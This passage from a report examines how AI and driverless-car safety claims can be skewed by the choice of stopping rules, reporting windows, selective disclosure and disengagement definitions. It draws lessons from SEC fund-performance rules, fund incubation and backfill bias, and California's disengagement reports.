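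This bound is crude for long records because it always stays at least 39% above the observed rate. Much tighter sequences exist, including those of Howard and co-authors, whose work Ramdas and colleagues build on. One way to get them is to spread the sceptic's money over many values of b, which also protects against a poor choice of b. If the true rate is 3, the fleet is better than the benchmark of 4, but with b = 2 alone M tends to shrink and may never reach 20. The analyst has to fix the values of b and their weights before seeing the data, or the proof fails.

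An incident that nobody has reported yet leaves M too high. If the software changed during the count, M = 20 is evidence that the rate was below the benchmark for at least part of that time, and that part may not include the present. M can also fall again after the company makes its claim, so later updates should give its current value.

### Are Bayesians immune?

A Bayesian analyst starts with prior odds between two hypotheses and multiplies them by the Bayes factor to get posterior odds. When the hypotheses are two fixed rates, the Bayes factor is M itself. Many Bayesians think the reason for stopping is irrelevant. In a 1963 review of Armitage's book on sequential trials, Frank Anscombe called sequential analysis "a hoax" and argued that experimenters should feel free to change their minds about when to stop, since only the actual observations matter. Armitage replied that he was not convinced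 science would gain if researchers put numbers on their prior beliefs, which are usually vague.

*Optional stopping* (Rouder, 2014) uses simulations to defend the Bayesian view that posterior odds keep their meaning whatever the stopping rule. The fleet example shows why. Suppose half of all fleets have a rate of 4, the other half have a rate of 2, and each company stops when M reaches 20. All the fleets with a rate of 2 get there eventually, and so do 5% of the others. (The 5% is exact because M rises smoothly and can't jump past 20.) So of every 21 companies that claim an improvement, 20 are right, which matches the odds of 20 to 1 that a Bayesian would have reported.

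But if only one fleet in ten has the lower rate, 31% of the claims are false. A Bayesian who knew this would have started from those odds and correctly reported about 2 to 1, while one who assumed even odds would still have reported 20 to 1.

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, object that analysts seldom have priors they truly believe. By varying Rouder's experiment, they show that resilience to optional stopping can break down with default or pragmatic priors, which most practical uses of Bayes factors involve. They distinguish four types of default prior, from some that cause no trouble to others that cause severe problems.

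Ramdas and colleagues single out priors that depend on the sample size or other aspects of the data. If the analyst hasn't decided when to stop, the sample size keeps changing, and such a prior changes with it. The sceptic is then no longer making one continuous series of bets. In an extreme case, an analyst who resets b to the observed rate every time they look at the data will sooner or later get M above 20 for a fleet that is no better than the benchmark.

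So Rouder is right about what the odds mean to someone who accepts the prior. Readers of a company's safety claim have little reason to accept the company's prior, so a limit on false claims is more useful to them. With a single benchmark rate, the company can offer both the odds and the limit by fixing its prior in advance and waiting for a Bayes factor of 20.

### Study periods and preregistration

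Existing guidance on driverless-car studies mostly concerns disclosure. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives fifteen recommendations for comparing the past crash rates of automated vehicles with a benchmark. Researchers from Waymo, its then competitor Cruise, insurers and universities helped write it. The checklist requires studies to state the date ranges of their data and how often their sources report. It recommends, but does not require, sensitivity analyses, which could include changing the dates. It also warns that changes in reporting or permit rules during a study can limit the findings.

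The RAVE checklist has no item requiring researchers to explain why their study ends when it does, or to say whether they chose the end before seeing the results. At most, the general requirement to discuss biases from analytical decisions covers this. In their later paper, the Waymo researchers want evaluators to publish their benchmarks and planned outcomes before a fleet has driven many miles, together with a calculation of when to expect significant results. Anyone could then check whether a claim came at the expected time.

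Preregistration makes such plans binding, or at least checkable, because researchers publicly record their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a template for behavioural experiments on AI models that covers the exact model version, the full prompts and the rules for excluding responses. Researchers may adapt the design as results come in if they wrote down the decision rules beforehand.

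Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it, to show how much freedom researchers can have. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the opposite effect.

One objection is that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost and short run time make it easy to search for a version that "works". Another objection is that researchers can run everything first and register afterwards. The preregistration template requires them to disclose their pilot tests and confirm that data collection has not begun, but Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie.

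In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers addressed this problem by registering a protocol on 25 March 2026 that committed them to testing models that did not yet exist. They used the first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test and treated five later models as exploratory follow-ups. They could not try the test on these models beforehand or wait for a model that gave the result they wanted.

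*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether developers published a verifiable plan before building the evaluation. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues for mandatory preregistration in AI research but acknowledges that it can cause stress and lengthen projects.

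These proposals mainly concern tests that end when the planned runs are complete. For a system already in use, the registered plan would also need a closing date, a schedule for checking the data, or a threshold such as M = 20.

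## Fixing the dates by rule: fund performance reporting

Financial regulators set the dates for investment funds' performance figures themselves, rather than relying on funds to commit to dates in advance. In the United States, a firm that advertises a portfolio's returns must usually show them for the last one, five and ten years, whether or not those periods are flattering. Researchers have also measured how much sellers can still mislead investors when the dates are fixed, which is useful to anyone designing similar rules for AI safety figures.

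### The rule for investment advisers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has a marketing rule for investment advisers, the firms that manage money for clients. The rule took effect in May 2021, and advisers had until November 2022 to comply. An advertisement that shows a portfolio's performance must give results for one, five and ten years with equal prominence, so an adviser can't put the best result in large type and the others in a footnote. If a portfolio is only seven years old, the advertisement must show one, five and seven years. Advisers may add other periods as long as they include the required ones.

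All the required periods must run at least to the end of the last calendar year. The SEC (2021) first proposed the "most recent practicable date", but a commenter objected that advisers who present annual returns would have to update them all year. An advertisement that meets the year-end minimum could still be misleading if newer quarterly figures exist and something has badly hurt the portfolio since December. An adviser also may not pick different end dates for the five-year and ten-year periods to show growth in each.

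The SEC requires fixed periods mainly because they are likely to show how a portfolio did under different market conditions. It also thinks a long record may prompt investors to ask why results changed. Commenters who supported the rule added that fixed periods make advertisements easier to compare and make cherry-picking harder.

Private funds, such as private equity funds, are exempt from reporting one-, five- and ten-year returns. They often advertise before they have a record, and their early returns tend to look bad because a new fund pays its set-up costs long before its investments pay off. Commenters argued that the required figures would be missing or confusing for such funds, and the SEC agreed. It exempted all private funds, partly because sorting them by type would have complicated the rule. A general ban on presenting periods unfairly still applies to them, but proving that a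 period is unfair must be much harder than proving that a ten-year figure is missing.

Some private funds have also tried to move the start date. A fund can borrow to buy an investment and collect investors' money a year later. If the investment grows by 30% in the three years after purchase, the return is 9.1% a year measured from the purchase and 14% a year measured from the day investors paid in, ignoring interest on the loan. Some advisers wanted to show the return before fees from the earlier date and the return after fees from the later one, which would make the fees look smaller. The SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2021), a page of staff answers to advisers' questions, has stated since 2024 that this would break the rule, because both figures must cover the same period.

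In March 2025 the staff relaxed their position on extracted performance, meaning the results of one investment or a group of investments taken from a portfolio. An adviser may now show such a result before fees only, for a single clearly disclosed period, on four conditions:

1. The advertisement labels the figure as gross, meaning before fees.
2. It also shows the whole portfolio's results, before and after fees.
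3. Those results are at least as prominent and easy to compare with the extract.
4. The period for the whole portfolio includes the entire period of the extract.

An adviser can therefore show a top-performing investment's best two years, but only alongside the whole portfolio's results for a period that includes those years. These answers are the staff's view and have no legal force.

### Mutual funds and the voluntary standard

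Mutual funds have their own advertising rules because they sell shares continuously. The SEC (2025) calls Rule 482 the most important of these. According to *Past Performance May Be an Illusion* (Phillips, Pukthuanthong and Rau, 2016), the rule requires advertised returns to cover one, five and ten years, running to the end of the latest calendar quarter. Funds may also show other periods, but not more prominently. Most add a three-year figure, perhaps because rating firms such as Morningstar use one.

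The advertisement must also warn that past performance does not guarantee future results. It must give a telephone number or website where investors can get figures through the latest month-end, unless it already includes them.

Form N-1A, the SEC's registration form for mutual funds, sets out what a fund's prospectus and shareholder reports must contain. The summary prospectus must include a bar chart and a table showing how returns have varied (K&L Gates, 2013). The chart has a bar for each of the last ten calendar years, and the fund must state its best and worst quarters. In shareholder reports, funds must graph what $10,000 would have become over ten years, next to a broad market index. They may no longer choose a longer period, according to Forvis' *New Fund Shareholder Report and Advertising Rules*. This stops funds from extending the graph to include strong returns from long ago,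 but it also means that every crash disappears from the graph after ten years.

Many investment firms also follow the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), a voluntary code from the CFA Institute, a professional association. A firm that adopts the code starts by showing at least five years of annual returns, or every year since the portfolios began if there are fewer than five. It then adds a year at a time until it shows ten. The returns are for composites, each of which combines all the portfolios a firm manages in the same way. Closed portfolios stay in the composite's past results. A commenter asked the SEC to accept ten separate annual returns in place of the one-, five- and ten-year figures, but the SEC lets advisers show the annual returns only in addition to those figures.

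### Funds that appear only if they did well

These dates don't prevent a seller from choosing which funds to show. In a practice called incubation, a fund company can start several small funds with its own money, keep them out of public view for a few years, and then open only the best to investors. The chosen fund's record covers every period the rules require, but investors never see the funds that failed.

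In *Mutual Fund Incubation*, Evans (2010) found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk. The incubated funds attracted more money when they opened to the public, but their advantage then disappeared. *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, an article from the Darden School of Business at Evans's university, adds that the study covered 1996 to 2005 and that managers incubated almost 25% of new funds. It also describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, but its performance in public was mediocre.

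Luck alone can produce records like this. Suppose a company starts twelve funds whose annual returns differ from the market's only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the best fund in the first year will beat the market by about 16 points, and the best fund over three years will beat it by about 9 points a year.

According to *Star Creation*, a law-review article on incubation, early returns are also good because some companies subsidise funds during incubation and stop when the funds go on sale. *Star Creation* calls the practice misleading and argues that the SEC should do more about it. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, confirm that incubated funds do better on average, by up to 3.41% a year, but find that many of the released funds had underperformed. These funds tended to have investment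 objectives that attract a lot of money, so a company could earn fees from them without a good record.

The marketing rule for advisers partly guards against this kind of selection. An adviser who advertises the results of similar portfolios may leave some out only if doing so does not make the results materially higher. But the rule does not cover advertisements for mutual funds.

### Histories added later and funds that vanish

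Hedge funds don't have to publish their returns, but many report them to commercial databases, mainly as marketing. A manager can wait for a good run before joining a database, then supply the fund's earlier returns as well. This creates backfill bias, because funds with poor early returns are less likely to join.

Jorion and Schwarz (2017), in *The Fix is In*, measured backfilling with two large databases that recorded when each fund joined. The median fund had 16 months of returns from before it joined, and about 5% of funds had more than ten years. The average return over all funds was 10.26% a year with the backfilled returns and 5.89% without them.

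Researchers usually try to correct for this by deleting the first 12 or 24 months of every fund's history. Jorion and Schwarz show that this doesn't work well, because so much of the backfill comes from funds with very long histories. After deleting 24 months, about 30% of the remaining returns were still backfilled. They recommend deleting everything from before the date a fund joined the database. This discards some genuine results, since a fund may have been open to investors earlier, but they think removing the bias is worth that small loss.

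Backfilling also changes the record of years that are long past. In one database's 2006 edition, 6% of the returns for 2005 were backfilled. By 2016 the share had reached 41%, because funds that joined in the meantime had added their earlier returns. Two analysts could therefore use the same dates and get different averages if they downloaded the data at different times.

Survivorship bias arises at the other end of a fund's life. If a database drops funds when they close, the remaining funds' average return is too high, because funds usually close after doing badly. Jorion and Schwarz cite an estimate by Malkiel and Saha that surviving hedge funds returned 8.4% a year more than dead ones. The bias in the average is smaller, because it also depends on how many funds have died. If dead funds would have supplied 40% of the returns, leaving them out raises the average by 0.4 × 8.4, or about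 3.4 percentage points. *Revisionary Hedge Fund History* (Swedroe, 2015) gives the usual estimate as 3 to 4%.

Databases have largely solved this problem by keeping the records of dead funds, which most have done since 1994. The remaining gap is in a fund's last months, because a manager about to close a failing fund has no incentive to report its final results.

### Advertising after a good run

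Even with fixed periods and an honest choice of fund, the seller decides when to advertise. In *Truth in Mutual Fund Advertising*, Jain and Wu (2000) examined 294 funds that advertised in *Barron's* or *Money* magazine in the mid-1990s and found that the funds had significantly outperformed their benchmarks before the advertisements. Jain and Wu wanted to know whether sponsors advertised funds they expected to keep doing well or simply used past results to bring in money.

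After the advertisements, the funds no longer beat their benchmarks, as regression to the mean would predict. They still attracted significantly more money than similar funds that had not advertised. All of these advertisements could have followed the rules on dates, because the rules apply only once a fund has decided to show its returns.

Funds also advertise their returns less when those returns are poor. Phillips and colleagues found that spending on magazine advertisements featuring a fund's returns fell from $28.5 million in 2005 to $1.6 million in 2009, after the financial crisis. A reader who saw only advertisements would have seen many results from the good years and very few from the crash.

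### When 2008 dropped out

US stocks returned −37.0, 26.5, 15.1, 2.1 and 16.0% in the years 2008 to 2012. The five-year annual return is the steady yearly rate that would have produced the same total growth:

(0.630 × 1.265 × 1.151 × 1.021 × 1.160)^(1/5) − 1 = 1.7%

A year later, 2013 replaced 2008 in the calculation. If stocks had been flat in 2013, the five-year figure would have risen to 11.5% only because 2008 had dropped out. Any return better than −37% would have raised it. Even after a 30% crash in 2013, a fund that tracked the market could have reported that its five-year return had more than doubled, to 3.8%. Stocks rose by 32.4% that year, and the five-year figure reached 17.9%. Dropping 2008 accounts for about 10 of the approximately 16 percentage points of improvement.

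| Returns to the end of | One year | Five years | Ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 16.0% | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| 2013, if stocks had been flat | 0.0% | 11.5% | 4.4% |
| 2013, actual | 32.4% | 17.9% | 7.4% |

In the flat case, the ten-year figure would have fallen while the five-year figure rose sharply, because 2003, a very good year, would have dropped out of the longer window. The year would look excellent to an investor who saw only the five-year figure, but one who saw all three figures would at least notice something odd.

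#### Do investors notice?

Phillips and colleagues tested whether this fools investors, using data on actively managed US stock funds from 1992 to 2010. Each monthly update to a one-year return adds the newest month and drops the 13th month back. Three- and five-year returns drop the 37th and 61st months back. Dropping a bad month raises the reported return just as adding a good one does, but it provides no new information about the fund.

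They ran 72 regressions, each relating the change in a fund's market share to its latest monthly return and one older monthly return, from 2 to 73 months back. If investors react to months dropping out of the reporting window, the coefficients for the 13th, 37th and 61st months should be unusually large and negative, because the worse the old return, the more the reported performance improves when it drops out.

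| Month's return | Coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| Latest month | 0.31 |
| 13th month back | −0.33 |
| 37th month back | −0.43 |
| 61st month back | −0.28 |
| Typical older month, ignoring sign | 0.145 |

So investors responded about as strongly to an old month dropping out as to a new one coming in. Their response to the 25th, 49th and 73rd months, which drop out of two-, four- and six-year returns, did not differ significantly from their response to a typical month. Funds don't usually report returns for those periods, which suggests that investors were reacting to the published figures.

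The pattern is imperfect. The coefficient for the 14th month was almost as large as that for the 13th, and the result for the 61st month is statistically weaker than those for the 13th and 37th. The effect also varies over time, since a crash produces waves of improvements one, three and five years later. The three-year return, which funds report by convention, has the largest coefficient, so the SEC's choice of periods is not the only cause.

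#### What fund companies do with it

A fund manager can predict these improvements years ahead. Phillips and colleagues quote one who, in January 2007, was waiting for a terrible quarter in early 2002 to drop out of the five-year figure: "I'm very anxious to roll off that quarter specifically."

Funds appear to plan around such dates. The link between a fund's reported returns and its advertising spending was about four times as strong when the year that had just dropped out was among the worst as when it was among the best. When old losses dropping out improved a fund's figures by one standard deviation, its expense ratio (yearly costs as a share of the fund's assets) also rose by 20%, because fund companies withdrew discounts, so existing investors paid more for the same fund.

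A simple remedy is to publish each period's returns separately, as in a prospectus bar chart or the annual returns under GIPS. Readers can then see which year has dropped out of the total and which has replaced it. But this only helps readers who look, and detailed fund data were already becoming much easier to get during the years of the study.

### Which rules would suit AI safety figures

Several fixed periods side by side would work for AI systems, for much the same reason as in the 2013 example. Suppose the invented fleet from earlier gets new software on 1 January of its second year, and then has two incidents in each of the next three months. It still drives 100,000 miles a month. These are its incident rates per million miles:

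| Figures to the end of | Last three months | Last twelve months | Since launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December | 6.7 | 15 | 15 |
| March | 20 | 11.7 | 16 |

The twelve-month rate falls by more than a fifth because the ten incidents from January to March of the first year drop out and only six replace them. The most recent rate triples over the same three months. Six incidents are too few to establish that the new software is worse, since the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 44 per million miles. But someone who saw only the twelve-month rate would conclude that the fleet was getting safer and would have no reason to investigate.

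Requiring a recent end date would also work for AI safety claims, but the last calendar year-end is too old for systems that change every few weeks. The end of the last quarter would be better, with a short delay to allow for late reports. The SEC's warning about bad news after the end date applies directly. If a company's figures end in June and one of its cars kills someone in August, the company should not advertise those figures in September without mentioning the death.

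The natural rule for young systems is the same as for young portfolios, which is to show everything since launch. The company must not be able to choose the launch date after seeing the results. Jorion and Schwarz's remedy suggests that the company should start the count when it commits to publishing, or at least show separately any earlier results it adds later. Waymo's record starts with its first rider-only mile, which leaves little room for choice.

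Rules for AI systems would also need to cover pilots that never reached the public. A small pilot that averages one incident a month has a 5% chance of having none in its first three months. If a company runs twelve such pilots, the chance that at least one has none is 46%. A company that announces only the incident-free pilot is doing what fund companies do with incubation, and the solution is to report all similar deployments together, including those it has shut down. The staff's conditions for extracted performance offer a reasonable compromise for a company that wants to highlight one city. It could do so if it also showed the results for all cities over a period that includes the whole period shown for that one.

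The exemption for private funds would be a bad model for AI safety reporting. An AI company could argue, as private funds did, that early results are unrepresentative because every new system has problems at first. But a young fund's poor returns partly reflect when its costs and gains appear in the accounts, while crashes in a fleet's first months injure people. Results from those months are also the best evidence of what to expect when the company launches its next system.

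Periods of five and ten years fit badly as well. A five-year figure for Waymo would include almost every driverless mile it has driven, so it would add almost nothing to the cumulative record. Shorter periods may contain too few incidents. It may be better to prescribe an amount of exposure rather than a length of time, as in the blocks of equal mileage that Scanlon and colleagues discuss. At Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a window of the latest ten million miles would contain about seven such crashes, with a relative error of nearly 40%. A window of a hundred million miles would reduce the error to about 12%, but a small fleet could take decades to drive that far.

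The assumption that a record belongs to one continuing product is the hardest to adapt. Funds also change when a manager leaves or the strategy shifts, but an AI company can replace its system overnight. Even if each version drove enough miles for a separate figure, a company with a bad record could start a new one by releasing a new version. Publishing the cumulative record, including withdrawn versions, next to the current version's figure would remove most of the benefit of doing so.

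## Deciding which driving is counted: California's disengagement reports

From 2014 to 2026, California fixed the dates for the yearly disengagement reports that companies testing self-driving cars sent to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Like the SEC's fixed dates for fund performance, this kept companies from picking a flattering end date. But they could still choose what to call a disengagement and which months to advertise, and a company with a deployment permit could do most of its driving without reporting any disengagements.

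### A fixed year with a long first period

The rule is in the California Code of Regulations, under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. Each report covered 1 December to 30 November and was due on 1 January. A new company's first report covered the period from the day it received its permit to 30 November of the following year, which could be 11 to 23 months.

This could delay public reporting for a long time. Uber briefly tested cars in San Francisco in December 2016 without a permit and received one the following spring. According to TTNews' *Self-Driving Cars Need Humans Less and Less, California Data Shows*, the company did not have to file a report until January 2019.

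The long first period also distorts comparisons with the second. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo in December 2016, had a first period of about 14 months. Its next report (Waymo, 2016) listed 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles for that period and 124 in 635,868 miles for the following 12 months. The company reported a 50% increase in mileage and noted that the first period was two months longer. Mileage per month rose by about 75%.

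The rate per mile, which fell from 0.80 to 0.20 disengagements per 1,000 miles, avoids most of this problem. But the extra two months include driving with older software, which can make the second year's improvement look larger.

### Averages within the year

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, reported 105 disengagements in 131,676 miles for the year to November 2017. Bigelow (2018), in *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, gives separate figures for the first and last three months. Subtracting these from the annual totals gives the figures for the middle six months. The table adds exact Poisson intervals.

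| Part of the year | Disengagements | Miles | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December to February | 30 | 11,839 | 395 | 276 to 585 |
| March to August | 63 | 57,148 | 907 | 709 to 1,180 |
| September to November | 12 | 62,689 | 5,224 | 2,990 to 10,100 |
| Full year | 105 | 131,676 | 1,254 | 1,040 to 1,530 |

Chance can't explain a thirteenfold difference between the first three months and the last three. The average of 1,254 miles describes neither period, so Cruise had a reasonable complaint if people used that average to judge the cars the company was running by November.

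Cruise responded by quoting a single month. On the day the DMV released the reports, it told journalists that its November rate was "equivalent to driving from SF to Detroit and back", in dense traffic all the way. That round trip is about 4,800 miles, which as a distance per disengagement is slightly worse than the average for the last three months. Choosing November over the whole autumn therefore didn't improve Cruise's figure, but it did make it less precise. If a third of the autumn's miles were in November, the rate is based on four or five disengagements. With four, the 95% interval would run from about 2,000 to 19,000 miles per disengagement.

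Cruise used this figure to support its confidence that it could safely launch a driverless service in 2019. But Bigelow found that Cruise drove 26% of the state's test miles that year and was involved in 21 of the 27 reported crashes. In both September and October it had more crashes than disengagements, which is possible because being rear-ended at a red light counts as a crash but not as a disengagement. Cruise attributed its crashes at least partly to testing almost entirely in San Francisco, where traffic is complex. Someone who saw only the disengagements would have thought the autumn was by far Cruise's safest period.

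Tesla's report for 2016 lists 182 disengagements in 550 miles. Although the report covers a year, all but a handful of the disengagements happened in four cars over one long weekend in October. Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, suggests that Tesla may have been filming a promotional video. The company had reported no disengagements the year before, and it reported no test driving in California the year after. These reports are therefore of little use for judging whether Tesla's technology improved.

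Even Waymo's monthly disengagement counts were often too small to interpret. Its rate was 0.10 per 1,000 miles in December 2015 and January 2016 combined, then 0.35 in February. But February had only seven disengagements, and the confidence interval for its rate, 0.14 to 0.73, includes the yearly average of 0.20.

### What counts as a disengagement

The rule covered disengagements in which the technology failed or safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. Drivers also take over for other reasons, such as giving passengers a smoother ride or letting traffic past. Waymo's cars switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, but the company reported only 124 of those switches for 2016.

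Waymo's engineers decided which driver takeovers to report by replaying them in a simulator to see what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. Harris writes that the company reported only the cases in which the car would have done something unsafe. Waymo calculated that the car would have hit something in nine of the 124 reported cases, compared with 13 in the previous period.

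The size of Waymo's improvement depends heavily on which of these events one counts.

| Event | Rate per 1,000 miles, first period | Rate per 1,000 miles, 2016 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All reported disengagements | 0.80 | 0.20 | −75% |
| Technology failures | 0.64 | 0.07 | −89% |
| Takeovers needed for safety | 0.16 | 0.13 | −19% |
| Collisions in simulation | 0.031 | 0.014 | −54% |

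Most of the 75% fall came from a drop in technology failures, such as broken connections and odd sensor readings. Waymo set the thresholds at which its software treated these as failures. Takeovers needed for safety rose from roughly 70 to 80 over 50% more miles, so the rate per mile fell, but by little enough that it could easily be chance. The fall in simulated collisions is larger, but it is based on only 22 events over both periods.

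Other companies counted differently. Bosch reported over 1,400 disengagements in 983 miles in 2016, but Harris warns that this does not mean Waymo's cars were thousands of times safer than Bosch's. Bosch later told Bigelow that it used its three cars in California only to test unusual situations, for systems it had no near-term plans to sell. Such tests ought to produce many disengagements.

#### Apple changes its count

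Apple changed its definition of a disengagement partway through its first report, which covered 14 April 2017 to 30 November 2018. According to AppleInsider's account of Apple's letter to the DMV explaining the change, until June 2018 the company counted every driver takeover and every time the software handed back control. From July it reported only "important" disengagements, meaning those that might have led to a safety-related event or a violation of the rules of the road.

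| Period | What Apple counted | Events | Miles | Miles per event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2017 to June 2018 | All disengagements | 76,557 | 24,604 | 0.32 |
| July to November 2018 | Important disengagements | 28 | 56,135 | 2,005 |
| Whole period | Both kinds added together | 76,585 | 80,739 | 1.05 |

Miles per event rose more than 6,000-fold. Some of that may be real improvement, but readers cannot tell how much, because the letter's figures do not include both counts for the same miles. Counting both ways for even a month or two would have let readers compare the old figures with the new.

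Reporters had to choose which figure to give for Apple's disengagements. AppleInsider reported 872 per 1,000 miles, the rate that had made Apple look like the worst performer in the state, while the totals in Apple's letter give 949. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) gave both one disengagement every 1.1 miles and one every 2,005 miles, and noted that Apple would rank much better if other companies used a similar threshold. 4brad's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* called the large number misleading because it included ordinary software warnings.

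In 2019, Apple reported 64 disengagements in 7,544 miles, or one every 118 miles. Claims Journal compared this with one every mile in 2018, which suggests a hundredfold improvement. But reported disengagements were seventeen times as frequent as in the last five months of 2018. Apple had told the DMV that it expected future reports to focus on important disengagements. If the 2019 report did so, those five months are the fairer comparison, although the cars may also have been driving in harder conditions in 2019.

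Apple reported 130 disengagements in 18,805 miles for 2020, or one every 145 miles. Fortune (2021) took this as a sign that the technology had improved, but if the true rate had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would still appear almost one time in five.

### Driving outside the reports

Companies needed a deployment permit to charge passengers for driverless rides. The disengagement reports excluded those trips, so total test mileage rose and fell as companies moved cars between testing and deployment permits.

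| Year to 30 November | Test miles with a safety driver | Driverless test miles | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 5,801,069 | 3,267,792 | 9,068,861 |
| 2024 | 3,945,171 | 552,895 | 4,498,066 |
| 2025 | over 4.8 million | 4.192 million | over 9 million |

The first two rows come from the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) and *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The driverless figure for 2025 comes from a California State Assembly hearing background paper, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

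Judged by these figures alone, self-driving in California halved in 2024. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) attributes the fall to Waymo's probable shift from testing to deployment. Cruise must also have contributed, since it lost its driverless permits in late 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Driverless testing fell by 83%, much more than testing with a safety driver, which fits both explanations. Meanwhile, passenger trips in driverless cars in San Francisco rose from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024.

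Much of Waymo's driving never appeared in the disengagement reports. The Assembly's paper puts Waymo's California mileage from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025 at 61.5 million. All companies together reported only about 23 million test miles over that period and slightly more. Even if Waymo had driven all of those, about three fifths of its miles would be missing from the reports.

The missing miles are not a random sample. A company moves its driving to a deployment permit when it thinks the system is ready, and keeps testing new vehicles, software and areas. This is the reverse of survivorship bias in hedge-fund databases, because here the successes drop out. A company's disengagement rate could rise even as its service improves, because the easier driving is no longer reported.

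#### The last reports

The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog compiled figures for three companies from the final set of reports, for the year to November 2025.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,300 to 99,300 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

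The three mileages add up to 4.7 million, so they apparently cover only testing with a safety driver. Zoox's figure is three times Waymo's, and chance doesn't explain the gap. But the companies may have tested on different roads, for different purposes, and used different criteria for what to report. The table also leaves out Waymo's passenger service, which by then accounted for most of the company's driving.

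Consumer Watchdog's headline was that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention. This treats Nuro's average of 646 miles between disengagements as a maximum. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, the chance of driving 700 miles without one is e^(−700/646), or about 34%. The drop from the previous year's average of 2,044 miles is more worrying. It is much larger than chance would plausibly explain, though Nuro was also preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and Lucid, and testing a new vehicle could produce more disengagements.

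### Whether the reports were useful

Waymo and Cruise both cited their disengagement rates favorably and later criticized the measure. In February 2019, Waymo (2019) published a chart of its rate and announced a 50% reduction, to one disengagement every 11,017 miles. A year later it wrote on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology. Cruise had used its November rate in 2018 to support its launch plans, but in January 2020 its co-founder Kyle Vogt called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use.

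Waymo and Cruise had both just improved on the measure when they objected to it, which suggests that poor results didn't prompt their objections. Waymo reached 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019, and Cruise reached 12,221, more than double its figure for the year before. The objections also have substance. Chris Urmson, who then ran the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that measuring companies this way would make test drivers reluctant to switch on autonomous mode.

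The disengagement rate counts only autonomous miles, so a company could improve it by having people drive through the difficult junctions. Aurora's test cars drove 39,729 miles on public roads in 2019, of which only 13,429 were autonomous. There is no sign that Aurora used human drivers to improve its rate, but a reader who saw only the rate could not have ruled it out.

A DMV spokesman said in 2020 that the reports were not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about technology, and later DMV releases repeated the warning. Newspapers ranked the companies anyway, partly because they had little other data for comparing them. Claims Journal described the reports as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. Arizona, Nevada and Michigan, where companies also tested, did not ask for similar figures.

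California standardised the reporting dates and the form, but not what counted as a disengagement. Companies had to report each car's monthly autonomous miles and describe the cause of every disengagement (California DMV, 2020). Those descriptions were probably more useful than the rates. Waymo's 2016 report attributed 51 of its 124 disengagements to software discrepancies, 30 to unwanted manoeuvres and 10 to reckless behaviour by other road users. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving, thought some of the companies' objections were valid but found others "disingenuous" because the companies could have explained their disengagements better.

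The reports were reasonably good for following one company over time if it kept the same definition of a disengagement and tested in similar places. Cruise's improvement during 2017 and its contrast with the company's crashes were visible only because of the reports.

### The rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026, California replaced disengagement reports with reports on miles driven and three kinds of event. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out how often companies must file each report.

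| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagements (old rule) | Yearly | Yearly | None |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | None | Quarterly |
| Immobilised vehicles | None | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |

A system failure is a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably, and companies report it when it makes a person take over. In deployment, this applies only to vehicles with someone ready to take over, so it does not cover an empty driverless taxi. An immobilised vehicle is a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely.

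Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Under every type of permit, companies must also report crashes in the format of the federal Standing General Order.

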